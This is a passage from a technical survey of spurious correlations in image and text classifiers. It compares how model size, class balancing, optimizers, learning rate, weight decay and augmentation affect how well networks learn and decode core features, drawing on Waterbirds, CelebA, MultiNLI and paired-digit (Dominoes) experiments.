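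Pham and colleagues also repeated the random-projection experiment on Waterbirds without reweighting. Worst-group error fell as they added projections, then levelled off at around 50% beyond 1,000 projections. These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues because the advantage that smaller models have over larger ones appears only under reweighting.

Larger pretrained networks may have learned better features from the same pretraining data, which would explain why the benefit of size disappears when training starts from random weights. This would also fit the results for BiT and the transformers, where size helped only after pretraining on the larger dataset.

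### Class balance and model size

*The Group Robustness is in the Details*, the 2024 study of class balancing during fine-tuning, argues that these results underestimate the benefit of size because the classes were unbalanced. In both Waterbirds and CelebA, the smallest group belongs to the smaller class. A network that is biased toward the larger class will therefore do badly on that group, even if it ignores the spurious feature.

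The study fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 on the image datasets and five sizes of BERT on the text datasets, with models ranging from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With suitable class balancing, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12 points among models that fitted all the training data and 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable balancing method, increasing model size either made no difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it, most severely on CivilComments.

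On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy continued to rise with model size after the models were large enough to fit all the training data, while on CivilComments it fell slightly. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, none of the BERT models fitted all the data, and larger ones did much better.

The study also reran Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, balancing greatly increased the benefit of model size. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not make larger ResNets better than smaller ones. Larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks did outperform smaller ones on CelebA.

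This study, like the two earlier studies of size, measures predictions. With the best balancing method, the base version of ConvNeXt-V2 reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on Waterbirds and 74.1% on CelebA, while last-layer retraining of an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 91.1% and 89.4%. The networks were trained differently, but the gap suggests that underweighting of core features still limited the balanced networks.

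### Spectral imbalance

Balanced classes still left accuracy gaps between groups, and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* looks for a cause in the representation. For each group g, it computes the covariance matrix, which describes how the representations spread around their mean:

covariance(g) = average over examples in g of (z − group mean)(z − group mean)ᵀ,

where z is an example's representation, written as a column of numbers. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ(g), is the variance along the direction in which the group spreads most. Within each class, the study then compares the minority group with the majority group:

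spectral ratio = λ(minority group) / λ(majority group).

The ratio was at least 1 for every class in all four datasets, except in one run on CelebA. So minority examples were more spread out than majority examples of the same class, a difference the study calls spectral imbalance.

A wider spread can cause errors even when two groups have the same mean. Suppose both group means lie 2 units from the decision boundary, on the correct side, and the representations are normally distributed. If a group's variance toward the boundary is 1, about 2% of its examples fall on the wrong side. If the variance is 4, about 16% do. Spread parallel to the boundary causes no errors, so the largest eigenvalue is only an indirect measure of the problem.

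In most cases, the class with the highest spectral ratio also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. But the group with the largest eigenvalue overall did not always have the worst accuracy. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a network may represent a group less consistently because it has seen few examples of it. The measurements come from one small ConvNeXt-V2 and one small BERT, so they do not show whether the imbalance shrinks as models grow.

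### BERT and DeBERTa by size

Izmailov and colleagues tested base and large versions of BERT and DeBERTa on MultiNLI, which allows a direct comparison of decoded core accuracy by model size. BERT-Large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-Base. The last row shows how well a linear decoder detects the spurious negation words. All values are percentages, and all except the average are for the worst group.

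| Measurement | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | DeBERTa-Base | DeBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded core accuracy | 73.8 | 76.6 | 82.3 | 84.8 |
| Base accuracy | 66.1 | 70.6 | 80.4 | 81.2 |
| Average accuracy | 82.3 | 84.6 | 88.9 | 90.2 |
| Decoded negation | 83.6 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 68.3 |

On this task, switching from BERT to DeBERTa raises decoded core accuracy about three times as much as moving from the base to the large size. The switch adds 8.5 points at the base size and 8.2 at the large size, while the larger size adds 2.8 points for BERT and 2.5 for DeBERTa. DeBERTa base beats BERT large by 5.7 points.

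The model families differ in several ways at once. DeBERTa uses a different form of attention, was pretrained on more text, and in these experiments accepted inputs of up to 220 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 150. The comparison by size is less confounded but covers only two sizes per family.

Larger models did not always have a better core feature before fine-tuning. BERT-Large's decoded accuracy started 3.0 points below BERT-Base's, so its later advantage developed during fine-tuning. DeBERTa-Large started 3.3 points ahead of DeBERTa-Base and finished 2.5 points ahead.

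Comparing the families only before retraining would have exaggerated the difference in how well they represent the core feature. DeBERTa-Base leads BERT-Base by 14.3 points before retraining and 8.5 after it, so DeBERTa both represents the feature better and weights it more suitably. The four models also follow the pattern from the image survey, with decoded core accuracy rising by about 1.4 points for each additional point of average accuracy.

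### How much core information four architectures lose

A network's decoded accuracy on the core feature may be low because of a spurious correlation or because the task is hard for that network. Comparing decoded accuracy between architectures therefore does not show how much of the core feature each one loses because of the correlation. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, separate the two causes by training every network on both clean and biased versions of the same data.

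In the clean version, the spurious feature is unrelated to the label. In the strongly biased version, the two agree in more than 99% of training images. The researchers then build a mixed network that has the biased network's extractor but a last layer trained on clean data. The two networks train in parallel, so the last layer can adapt to the extractor as it develops. The extra error then splits into two parts:

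error of biased network − error of clean network
= (error of biased network − error of mixed network)
+ (error of mixed network − error of clean network).

Training the last layer on clean data removes the first part, so that part measures bad weighting. The second part remains, and Tsoy and Konstantinov call it core feature forgetting by the extractor. The term means only that the biased extractor supports the task less well than the clean one, whether or not the network ever learned the feature.

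The next table gives their measurements for four ImageNet-pretrained networks. Each cell shows the total rise in test error, in percentage points, then a slash and the approximate part due to the extractor. In this version of CIFAR-10, the spurious feature is a small digit in the corner of each photo.

| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 22.8 / 7.5 | 15.3 / 5.1 | 45.2 / 11.0 |
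| ResNet-18 | 16.1 / 5.3 | 13.5 / 2.7 | 21.0 / 5.0 |
| DeiT-Ti (transformer) | 17.9 / 5.6 | 14.6 / 2.2 | 14.1 / 2.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.1 / 2.0 | 15.0 / 1.8 | 9.7 / 1.9 |

The last layer accounts for between 67% and 88% of the added error in every case, so bad weighting is the larger problem for all four architectures. ConvNeXt-T's extractor adds the least error on each dataset and VGG-11's adds the most, although both networks are convolutional. DeiT-Ti, the transformer, falls between them and is close to ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. Size may explain part of ConvNeXt-T's advantage, since it has several times as many parameters as DeiT-Ti.

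These are average errors on balanced or randomly paired test images, not worst-group errors, and the clean last layer was trained on far more unbiased data than last-layer retraining normally uses. Still, the experiment is more direct evidence than base accuracy that some architectures preserve the core feature better than others.

The transformer generally learned the spurious feature in earlier layers than the convolutional networks did. But architecture explained only 9.1% of the variation in where the networks lost the core feature, less than the optimizer or the frequency of the spurious correlation did.

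### Size in recent vision and language models

Recent results for larger vision models mostly come from tests of new methods. *$A^2$* (2026) reports Waterbirds scores for classifiers built on two sizes of DINOv2, using only the center of each image. Worst-group accuracy was 78.7% with the 21-million-parameter version and 94.9% with the 1.1-billion-parameter version. Last-layer retraining raised the small version to 90.4%, most of the way to the large version's score, so much of the larger model's advantage may lie in how the classifier weights the features. The comparison is imperfect because the study gives no retrained score for the large version, and cropping to the center also removes part of the misleading background.

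*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests a method that makes representations less sensitive to backgrounds, using a version of Waterbirds with a correlation strength of 100%. The table shows worst-group accuracy for three sizes of two vision-language models.

| Image network | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 93.7 | 95.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | 94.0 | 95.6 |

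Most of the improvement comes from the first increase in size. The second adds only 0.3 points for each model, less than the variation between runs. All of these scores include the background-removal method, so they show that size adds little when that method is used. They don't measure how well the original representations encode the core feature.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines three Tülu 3 language models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, that were fine-tuned on the same examples. These examples contain accidental correlations. For instance, the phrase "Write a Python function" tends to precede answers without an introductory sentence, and requests in Malay or Indonesian tend to receive short answers. The study compared each model's responses to prompts with and without such a trigger. The smallest model followed the correlations most consistently, but all three had clearly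 learned them, and there was no obvious trend with size.

That experiment measures only behavior, so it doesn't show whether the larger models represent the intended basis for an answer any better. The 2022 experiments decoded a core feature before and after fine-tuning across several sizes of BERT and DeBERTa, but none of these three studies does this for any model.

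## Optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and augmentation

Two networks with the same architecture, pretraining and data can learn different features if their training settings differ. In one set of experiments, changing the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) shifted decoded core accuracy by up to 23 points. Moderate weight decay mainly affected how strongly the last layer used each feature. Data augmentation usually made little difference to decoded accuracy, but a few combinations of method and dataset lowered it substantially.

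### How Adam differs from SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam are the standard optimizers for neural networks. Both compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples, but they use it differently:

SGD: change in weight = −learning rate × gradient
Adam: change in weight = −learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient).

Adam divides an average of each weight's recent gradients by the square root of an average of their squares, which removes most of the gradient's scale. If the gradients for two weights stay at 1 and 0.01, SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by the same amount. A feature that produces only small gradients can therefore develop much faster under Adam than under SGD.

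*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the consequences for a two-layer network. Each example in its artificial data has two informative numbers. One is high for positive examples and low for negative ones, so a straight boundary separates the classes fairly well. The other is near zero for negative examples and clearly above or below zero for positive ones, so using it requires a bent boundary.

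Gradient descent provably turns every unit toward the simpler input feature, so the decision boundary is straight. In a version of Adam without the running averages, each step depends only on the sign of the gradient, so many units grow equally in both directions and the boundary bends. In simulations, this raised test accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a fixed last layer and a simplified loss. Its setup also has no spurious feature, since both numbers are valid evidence for the label. The proof explains why Adam can produce more varied features, but it doesn't show that Adam favors core features over spurious ones.

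### Decoded features on Boolean data

Vasudeva and colleagues tested that on artificial data in which every input is a list of 50 values, each +1 or −1. Eight values determine the label through a complex rule, one is a spurious feature with a correlation strength of 90%, and 41 are irrelevant. They trained a three-layer network with 20 units per hidden layer on 10,000 examples for 80,000 epochs, and tuned the learning rate for each optimizer. They then fitted new last layers to predict either the core rule or the spurious feature.

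The table shows the correlation between these decoders' answers and the correct ones, averaged over five runs. A correlation of 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy and 1 to 100%. The measurements come from points in training where both optimizers had reached a similar loss.

| Starting weights | Core: SGD | Core: Adam | Spurious: SGD | Spurious: Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, full scale | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
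| Normal, 1/10 scale | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Normal, 1/100 scale | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Uniform (software default) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The top row is the paper's main result. Because the last layers are new, the difference must come from the representation, where Adam produced a better core feature and a weaker spurious one. The training curves show that both networks learned the spurious feature early. The Adam network soon lost most of it, while the SGD network kept it and slowly learned the core rule.

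The size of the gap depends heavily on the starting weights. Adam's lead on the core rule is 0.36 in the top row but only 0.08 to 0.14 in the others, and its lead with the default weights is no larger than the variation between SGD runs. The 0.51 is also less impressive than it looks, because a decoder that always answered +1 would reach 0.27. The core rule adds eight terms that are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and it labels ties +1, so +1 is the more common label.

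Adam did better than SGD both with longer training and with a harder rule. By the end of training, Adam's core correlation was 0.94 to 0.96 for all four kinds of starting weights, compared with 0.51 to 0.81 for SGD. With the default starting weights and nine core values instead of eight, Adam reached 0.70 and SGD reached 0.23.

### Adam and SGD on images and text

Vasudeva and colleagues also decoded the core feature from ResNets trained from random weights on Dominoes, a dataset of images that each pair a spurious digit with a car or truck. The table gives worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining.

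| Network and correlation strength | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 95% | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 60.4 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-34, 95% | 59.3 | 82.7 |
| ResNet-34, 99% | 47.6 | 69.1 |

No network scored above 15% in the worst group before retraining, so base accuracy would not have shown most of the difference between the optimizers. Adam's advantage over SGD of 11 to 23 points is far larger than any effect of group DRO on decoded accuracy. However, SGD used a learning rate of 0.001, which later work suggests is a poor choice for such images. The paper reports no search for a better one, so some of the gap may come from the learning rate.

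The evidence from pretrained networks is weaker because it covers only base accuracy. With a ResNet-50, Adam's worst-group accuracy was 1.5 points higher than SGD's on Waterbirds and 0.6 points higher on CelebA, both within the variation between runs. With BERT, Adam's advantage was 12.8 points on MultiNLI and 25.9 on CivilComments. SGD's average accuracy on CivilComments was also 10.7 points lower, so it may simply have trained the language model badly.

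### When the core feature is the stronger one

Equal steps help a weak core feature catch up with a strong spurious one, but they can also help a weak spurious feature. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) demonstrated this with Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. Muon adjusts each matrix of weight changes to have equal strength in all its independent directions. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same rate.

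In one experiment, a convolutional network learned to classify images of handwritten digits, each with one added pixel whose position revealed the class. It was tested on digits without the pixel. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the training pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. SGD also outperformed Adam in this setup. When the pixel is faint, the digit is the stronger feature, so an optimizer that learns the strongest feature first has an advantage.

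These are peak accuracies during training, and identifying the peak requires test images without the pixel. The experiment also measured only predictions, so the core feature may have been equally decodable after training with either optimizer.

### Preconditioning and the directions of the data

Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix before each step, so that training moves farther in some directions than in others. Yoshida and Nitanda (2025), in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, used it to place several optimizers on one scale. Their matrix is a power p of the covariance matrix of the inputs. A direction in which the inputs have variance λ then affects learning in proportion to

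λ^(p + 1).

The last column below compares a direction of variance 25 with one of variance 1. The match between optimizers and powers is approximate.

| Power p | Optimizer | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SAM, which seeks flat regions of the loss | 625 to 1 |
| 0 | Gradient descent | 25 to 1 |
| −0.5 | Adam | 5 to 1 |
| −1 | Second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss | 1 to 1 |

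To test the effect on spurious features, Yoshida and Nitanda added a faint noise pattern to handwritten digits, with a different pattern for each class. The digits mostly occupy high-variance directions, and the noise matters most in directions where the digits vary little. All optimizers scored near the maximum on ordinary validation data. On test images where the noise did not match the label, SAM did best, followed by gradient descent and then the second-order methods. When the noise defined the label and the digit was spurious, the order reversed. Varying p within a single optimizer produced the same reversal.

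Two further results indicate that preconditioning changes the features themselves. For a network with one unit and a fixed output weight, Yoshida and Nitanda prove that every power p gives the same final loss, but a higher p makes the unit more sensitive to high-variance directions. They also trained small networks on one artificial task, froze the first layer and refitted the second layer for another task that depended on different directions. Using p = −1 gave the best results on the new task, whether the original task depended on high- or low-variance directions. The procedure resembles last-layer retraining, but the original task contained no spurious correlation.

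### Large learning rates

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate up to the point where training became unstable, and found that robustness generally increased with the learning rate. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy (%) they obtained on test images without the spurious correlation.

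| Dataset (core feature; spurious feature) | Correlation strength | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (digit; its color) | 97.5% | 68.3–91.5 | 55.7–86.4 |
| Double MNIST (dim digit; bright digit) | 97.5% | 85.4–95.6 | 42.0–95.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR (object; digit) | 90% | 26.2–47.5 | 23.3–34.4 |

A small fully connected network gained only about 3 points on each of the first two datasets. On CelebA, a pretrained transformer's worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

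Their explanation concerns the early phase of training, when the network already uses the spurious feature and gets the minority examples wrong. Large steps quickly increase the scale k of the network's scores. If every example lies at distance 1 from the decision boundary, the losses are

majority example: log(1 + exp(−k))
minority example: log(1 + exp(k)).

When minority examples make up 2.5% of the data, they supply about 10% of the total loss at k = 1 and 95% at k = 5. Confident errors therefore act like a strong reweighting toward the minority groups before the network has had time to memorize them. In the experiments, final accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from minority examples during training. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photos, lowering the learning rate after 1,000 steps preserved almost all of the benefit of the higher rate, which also suggests that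 the effect occurs early in training.

Barsbey and colleagues measured class selectivity instead of retraining the last layer. A unit in the last hidden layer has high class selectivity when it responds mainly to one class. The test data did not contain the correlation, so high selectivity indicates sensitivity to the core feature. On Colored MNIST, average selectivity in the ResNet-18 ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 across learning rates. The representation clearly changed, but a linear decoder can combine many weakly selective units, so decoded core accuracy might have changed much less.

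The learning rate is also not the only effective setting. The next table shows the best ResNet-18 accuracy from tuning one setting at a time, and from combining a high learning rate with a penalty on squared weights.

| Setting | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2 | 96.4 | 47.5 |
| Batch size | 90.3 | 96.6 | 46.2 |
| Momentum | 91.2 | 95.7 | 46.4 |
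| Squared-weight penalty | 89.7 | 97.1 | 47.1 |
| High learning rate plus penalty | 94.3 | 97.8 | 48.3 |

The first four rows differ by at most 2.5 points on any dataset, far less than the gap between results with a poor and a good learning rate. Much of the reported benefit may therefore come from replacing a bad default with any of several better settings.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step and usually acts much like a squared-weight penalty. Izmailov and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with decay values from 0 to 0.01. On CelebA, zero decay gave the lowest base accuracy in the worst group, about 5 points below the best value, but the highest decoded accuracy. On Waterbirds, zero decay was also worse before retraining but nearly optimal afterwards. On both datasets, decay seems to have reduced the last layer's reliance on the spurious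 feature without improving the core feature. FMOW was the only image dataset where some decay appeared to improve the representation.

For BERT on MultiNLI, they tested much larger values. All accuracies except the average are for the worst group.

| Weight decay | Decoded core accuracy | Decoded negation | Base accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8 | 83.6 | 66.1 | 82.3 |
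| 1 | 74.6 | 90.1 | 63.2 | 81.4 |
| 3 | 66.0 | 94.4 | 43.0 | 74.5 |
| 10 | 39.9 | 66.0 | 23.4 | 63.5 |
| 30 | 28.9 | 59.3 | 15.2 | 57.0 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 53.0 | 1.7 | 46.4 |

A weight decay of 1 lowers base accuracy by 2.9 points and raises decoded accuracy by 0.8 points, a gain too small to count as an improvement without repeated runs. A weight decay of 3 or more damages the representation itself, and retraining the last layer cannot repair it.

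A likely cause is that weight decay pulls the weights toward zero and away from their pretrained values. With the study's learning rate and number of steps, a weight that received no gradient would keep about 72% of its pretrained value at a decay of 1, 38% at 3 and 4% at 10. The results at a decay of 3 fit this explanation, because the core feature deteriorates while negation words become as easy to decode as in a BERT trained from random weights.

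Barsbey and colleagues found a more favorable effect in networks without pretraining. On Colored MNIST, tuning the squared-weight penalty raised accuracy from 71.7% to 89.7%. Selectivity peaked at 0.87, higher than with any learning rate alone. Weight penalties may help more when there are no pretrained features to lose, but no experiment has compared decoded accuracy with and without pretraining.

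### Data augmentation

Data augmentation randomly alters the training images to give the network more variety. Izmailov and colleagues compared no augmentation, random crops and flips, and three more elaborate methods. MixUp blends pairs of images and their labels, random erasing covers a rectangle with grey, and AugMix blends several altered versions of the same image.

AugMix gave the best decoded accuracy on all four image datasets, but its advantage was small. Networks trained without augmentation were competitive everywhere except on the chest X-rays.

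MixUp had the largest effect, reducing decoded accuracy on FMOW from 42% to 30%, although it helped on Waterbirds and CelebA. A 12-point loss after retraining means that the representation got worse. The loss is also larger than the 9-point gain from the best alternative architecture on the same dataset. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that blending detailed satellite images makes them too hard to learn from.

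Random erasing lowered decoded accuracy on Waterbirds. The bird is small, so a grey rectangle can hide it completely while leaving much of the background visible, which would encourage the network to use the background. The direct evidence for this explanation is weak, because a decoder for the background scored 91.8% with random erasing and 91.4% without augmentation, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

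## Paired images with a 95, 99 or 100 percent spurious correlation

Several of the experiments above used paired images called Dominoes, which let researchers choose how hard the core feature is to learn compared with the spurious one. They cannot easily do this with photographs of birds or faces. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST dataset. The digit is easy to learn and serves as the spurious feature. The bottom half defines the label and shows something harder to learn, such as a garment or a vehicle. Researchers can adjust the difficulty of the core feature by changing the bottom picture, and the strength of the correlation by changing how often each digit appears with its usual class of bottom picture.

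### Extreme simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used such images to study simplicity bias, the tendency of training to produce simple classifiers. In their version, a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 always with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to predict the label. They trained four image networks, including a ResNet-50, on 50,000 of these images.

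Replacing the digit half of each image with the digit half of a random image scrambled the network's scores completely, while replacing the vehicle half in the same way had essentially no effect, so the network relied almost entirely on the digit. A GoogLeNet trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%, so they were not too hard to learn.

Shah and colleagues also ran the test on artificial data, where they could define simplicity exactly. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because positive examples lie above zero and negative ones below. A five-slab feature needs four, because the classes alternate over five separate ranges of values. When one linear feature and 249 more complex ones all predicted the label perfectly, the networks used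 only the linear one.

In a network with one hidden layer, training provably gives a linear feature far more weight than a three-slab feature. The ratio of the weights grows roughly as √d, where d is the number of inputs. The weights on the three-slab feature hardly move from their random starting values, so in this case the hidden layer itself fails to learn the feature. The proof covers only a short period of training.

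The bias toward simple features can persist even when the simple feature is less reliable than the complex ones. In another dataset, the linear feature was close to zero in 10% of examples, where it carried no information about the label. A classifier using only this feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any of the seven-slab features could reach 100%. Fully connected networks still used only the linear feature and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

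### Results at three correlation strengths

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues pointed out that Shah and colleagues had tested paired images only at a correlation strength of 100% and looked only at predictions. They repeated the experiment at 95%, 99% and 100% with three core features: the digits 7 and 9, coats and dresses, and cars and trucks. For each combination, they trained a ResNet-20 from random weights for 500 epochs.

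The next table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. "Black top" means that the test images have a black area in place of the digit. "Optimal" is the accuracy of a network trained and tested on images with a black top half.

| Core feature | Correlation strength | Normal images | Black top | Decoded | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 95% | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 7 or 9 | 99% | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
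| 7 or 9 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Coat or dress | 95% | 83 | 92 | 95 | 97 |
| Coat or dress | 99% | 72 | 78 | 94 | 97 |
| Coat or dress | 100% | 0 | 0 | 90 | 97 |
| Car or truck | 95% | 82 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Car or truck | 99% | 0 | 62 | 81 | 90 |
| Car or truck | 100% | 0 | 0 | 62 | 90 |

When the spurious correlation is 95%, decoded accuracy is within two points of the optimum for all three core features. The networks also use these features in their own predictions, which are at least 82% accurate in the worst group. A small share of counterexamples was therefore enough to prevent the extreme bias that Shah and colleagues found with the same kind of image.

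Kirichenko and colleagues also describe decoded accuracy at 99% correlation as almost optimal. That description fits the digits and garments, but accuracy on vehicles is 9 points below optimal, which suggests some damage to the representation. Underweighting is still the larger problem, since retraining the last layer raises accuracy on vehicles from 0% to 81%.

At 100% correlation, every network scores 0% in the worst group on normal images. The digits can still be decoded almost perfectly and the garments with 90% accuracy, but accuracy for the vehicles drops to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

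### The blank-half problem

With a black top half, all three networks trained with a 100% spurious correlation also score 0%. At least one of them still contains the core feature, since a new last layer trained on its features can tell 7s from 9s with 99% accuracy. The black area causes the 0% scores. A handwritten 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may treat an empty top half as a 1.

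The toy formula from the first section, score = a × c + b × s, shows how this can hide a good core feature. Let a positive score mean the class that goes with the digit 1, and suppose that a is 1, b is 4 and a black top half produces s = 0.5. The score is then

core feature for the class of 1 (c = 1): 1 + 2 = 3
core feature for the class of 0 (c = −1): −1 + 2 = 1.

Both scores are positive, so the classifier assigns every image to the class of 1. Accuracy is 100% for that class and 0% for the other, even though c is correct in every image. Low accuracy on images with a black top half can therefore come from the blank area alone.

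The same problem affects *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), which pairs the same core feature with easy and hard spurious features. The spurious top halves of the images included digits, garments, house numbers and Japanese characters, in one case with a small white patch that indicated the class. With the top half blank, accuracy stayed above 98% when the spurious half had been harder to learn than the core half, but fell to about 50% when it had been easier. This clearly shows that difficulty affects what a network relies on. However, a network that predicts the same class for every blank-topped image would also score 50%, so the low scores do not show that the core feature was missing from the representation.

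### Learned features and borrowed features

Decoding avoids blanking half of the image, but it can overstate the quality of the core features when the spurious correlation is 100%. The baseline in the next table is the network, described earlier, that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on the top digits alone. This is a stricter baseline than an untrained network.

| Core feature | Floor | Decoded, 99% correlation | Decoded, 100% correlation |
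|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Coat or dress | 92.1 | 94 | 90 |
| Car or truck | 61.4 | 81 | 62 |

At 100%, only the digits 7 and 9 are clearly above the floor. Features for recognizing a 0 or a 1 are enough to reach the 90% for garments. The strongest evidence of learning comes from the vehicles at 99%, where decoded accuracy is 20 points above the floor. The network must have learned a good deal about cars and trucks, even though it scored 0% in the worst group before retraining.

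Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the core feature can be decoded with high accuracy if the correlation is below 100%, or if the difference in complexity between the core feature and the simpler spurious one is smaller than that between vehicles and digits. Their baseline supports the first condition better than the second, because garments can be decoded with high accuracy at 100% correlation without any sign that the network learned them from the task.

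### Why the vehicles disappear at 100%

The correlation strength limits how much a network can gain from the core feature. Consider a classifier that uses only the digit and gives its answers with the best level of confidence. If r is the correlation strength, its average training loss is

loss = −r × ln(r) − (1 − r) × ln(1 − r).

A model that uses only the spurious half of each image can reach an average cross-entropy loss as low as 0.199 nats at 95% correlation, 0.056 at 99% and zero at 100%. Learning to recognize the vehicles in the other half can remove the remaining loss at 95% and 99%. At 100% no loss remains, and it is impossible to tell from the labels which half defines the class.

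A perfect correlation does not always prevent a network from learning the core feature. Telling 7 from 9 is harder than telling 0 from 1, but probably much easier than telling cars from trucks, so a network may make progress on it before the top digit has brought the loss close to zero. The two digit tasks can also share features, such as detectors for pen strokes. Telling cars from trucks takes longer to learn and shares few features with the digit task. By the time the network could make progress on it, the network already classifies the training images correctly and confidently using the top digit, which leaves almost no gradient to learn from. The failure therefore requires both a perfect correlation and a core feature that is slow to learn.

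This explanation fits the table, but the experiment does not isolate complexity. Vehicles are both harder than garments and less similar to digits, and either difference could explain their lower score. Testing a core feature as hard as the vehicles but more similar to handwritten digits would help separate the two.

Neither the size of the network nor the number of images is likely to be the main obstacle. In Shi and colleagues' experiment on similar image pairs with a perfect correlation, self-supervised networks learned a good core feature, while supervised networks did not.

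A correlation below 100% does not guarantee that a network learns the core features. In the artificial dataset of Shah and colleagues, networks relied on a linear feature that allowed only 95% accuracy and ignored other features that were perfectly predictive. The linear feature's values are near zero in the uninformative examples, so errors on them add little to the loss, and a large network can memorize their labels. In the paired images with a 95% correlation, by contrast, the other 5% show a clear digit of the wrong kind, so a network that relies on the digit makes confident errors on them. Shah and colleagues did not decode the complex features, so their networks may also have represented features they did not use.

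Theory suggests that the number of examples matters. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a core feature that depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. It proves that a sample size shown in earlier work to be enough for learning this feature is no longer enough when a linear spurious feature is also present.

### Colored digits

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested ColorMNIST, in which the core and spurious features occupy the same pixels. The five classes are pairs of digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), and each class usually appears in its own color. They trained a small convolutional network for five epochs and retrained its last layer on digits with random colors. The table shows worst-group accuracy over three runs.

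| Correlation strength | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

Without the correlation, the same network reached 94.5%. Up to a correlation strength of 95%, decoded accuracy falls by at most 3 points, even though base accuracy falls by more than half. The largest drop in decoded accuracy, 11 points, comes between 95% and 99.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues set aside a tenth of MNIST's 60,000 training images, so about 270 counterexamples remain at 99.5%. Removing these lowers decoded accuracy by only 3 more points.

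Guessing would give 20%, so 77.3% at a perfect correlation is a good result. But this experiment has no floor like the one for the paired images. A network has to process a digit's strokes to detect their color, and some of the resulting features may help identify its shape even if the network learned nothing about shape from the labels.

### Later tests at high correlation strengths

The result for cars and trucks at 95% also depends on the training settings. In the optimizer comparison described earlier, Vasudeva and colleagues used the same task and found clearly higher decoded accuracy with Adam than with SGD.

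*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that last-layer retraining was not enough when the digit was a very strong cue, and suggests that the intermediate layers had lost some of the core information. The network had mainly lost the finer distinctions within broad categories. It still separated animals from vehicles with 96.83% accuracy, compared with 98.30% for a baseline network. The car-and-truck task of Kirichenko and colleagues tests only a fine distinction, so its result at 100% correlation may overstate how much a network forgets about an object.

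Pretraining makes the problem less severe. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), a pretrained network was more robust on paired images across a range of correlation strengths. Kirichenko and colleagues also fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on photographs after removing the minority groups. On CelebA, retraining the last layer on balanced data then raised worst-group accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0%, compared with 73.1% from ImageNet features alone. This is a milder test than the paired images at 100%. Without blond men, every man in the training set has non-blond hair, but the network still has to recognize hair color to classify the women. On Waterbirds, where removing the minority groups makes the correlation perfect, the retrained network scored 89.9%, barely more than ImageNet features give without fine-tuning.

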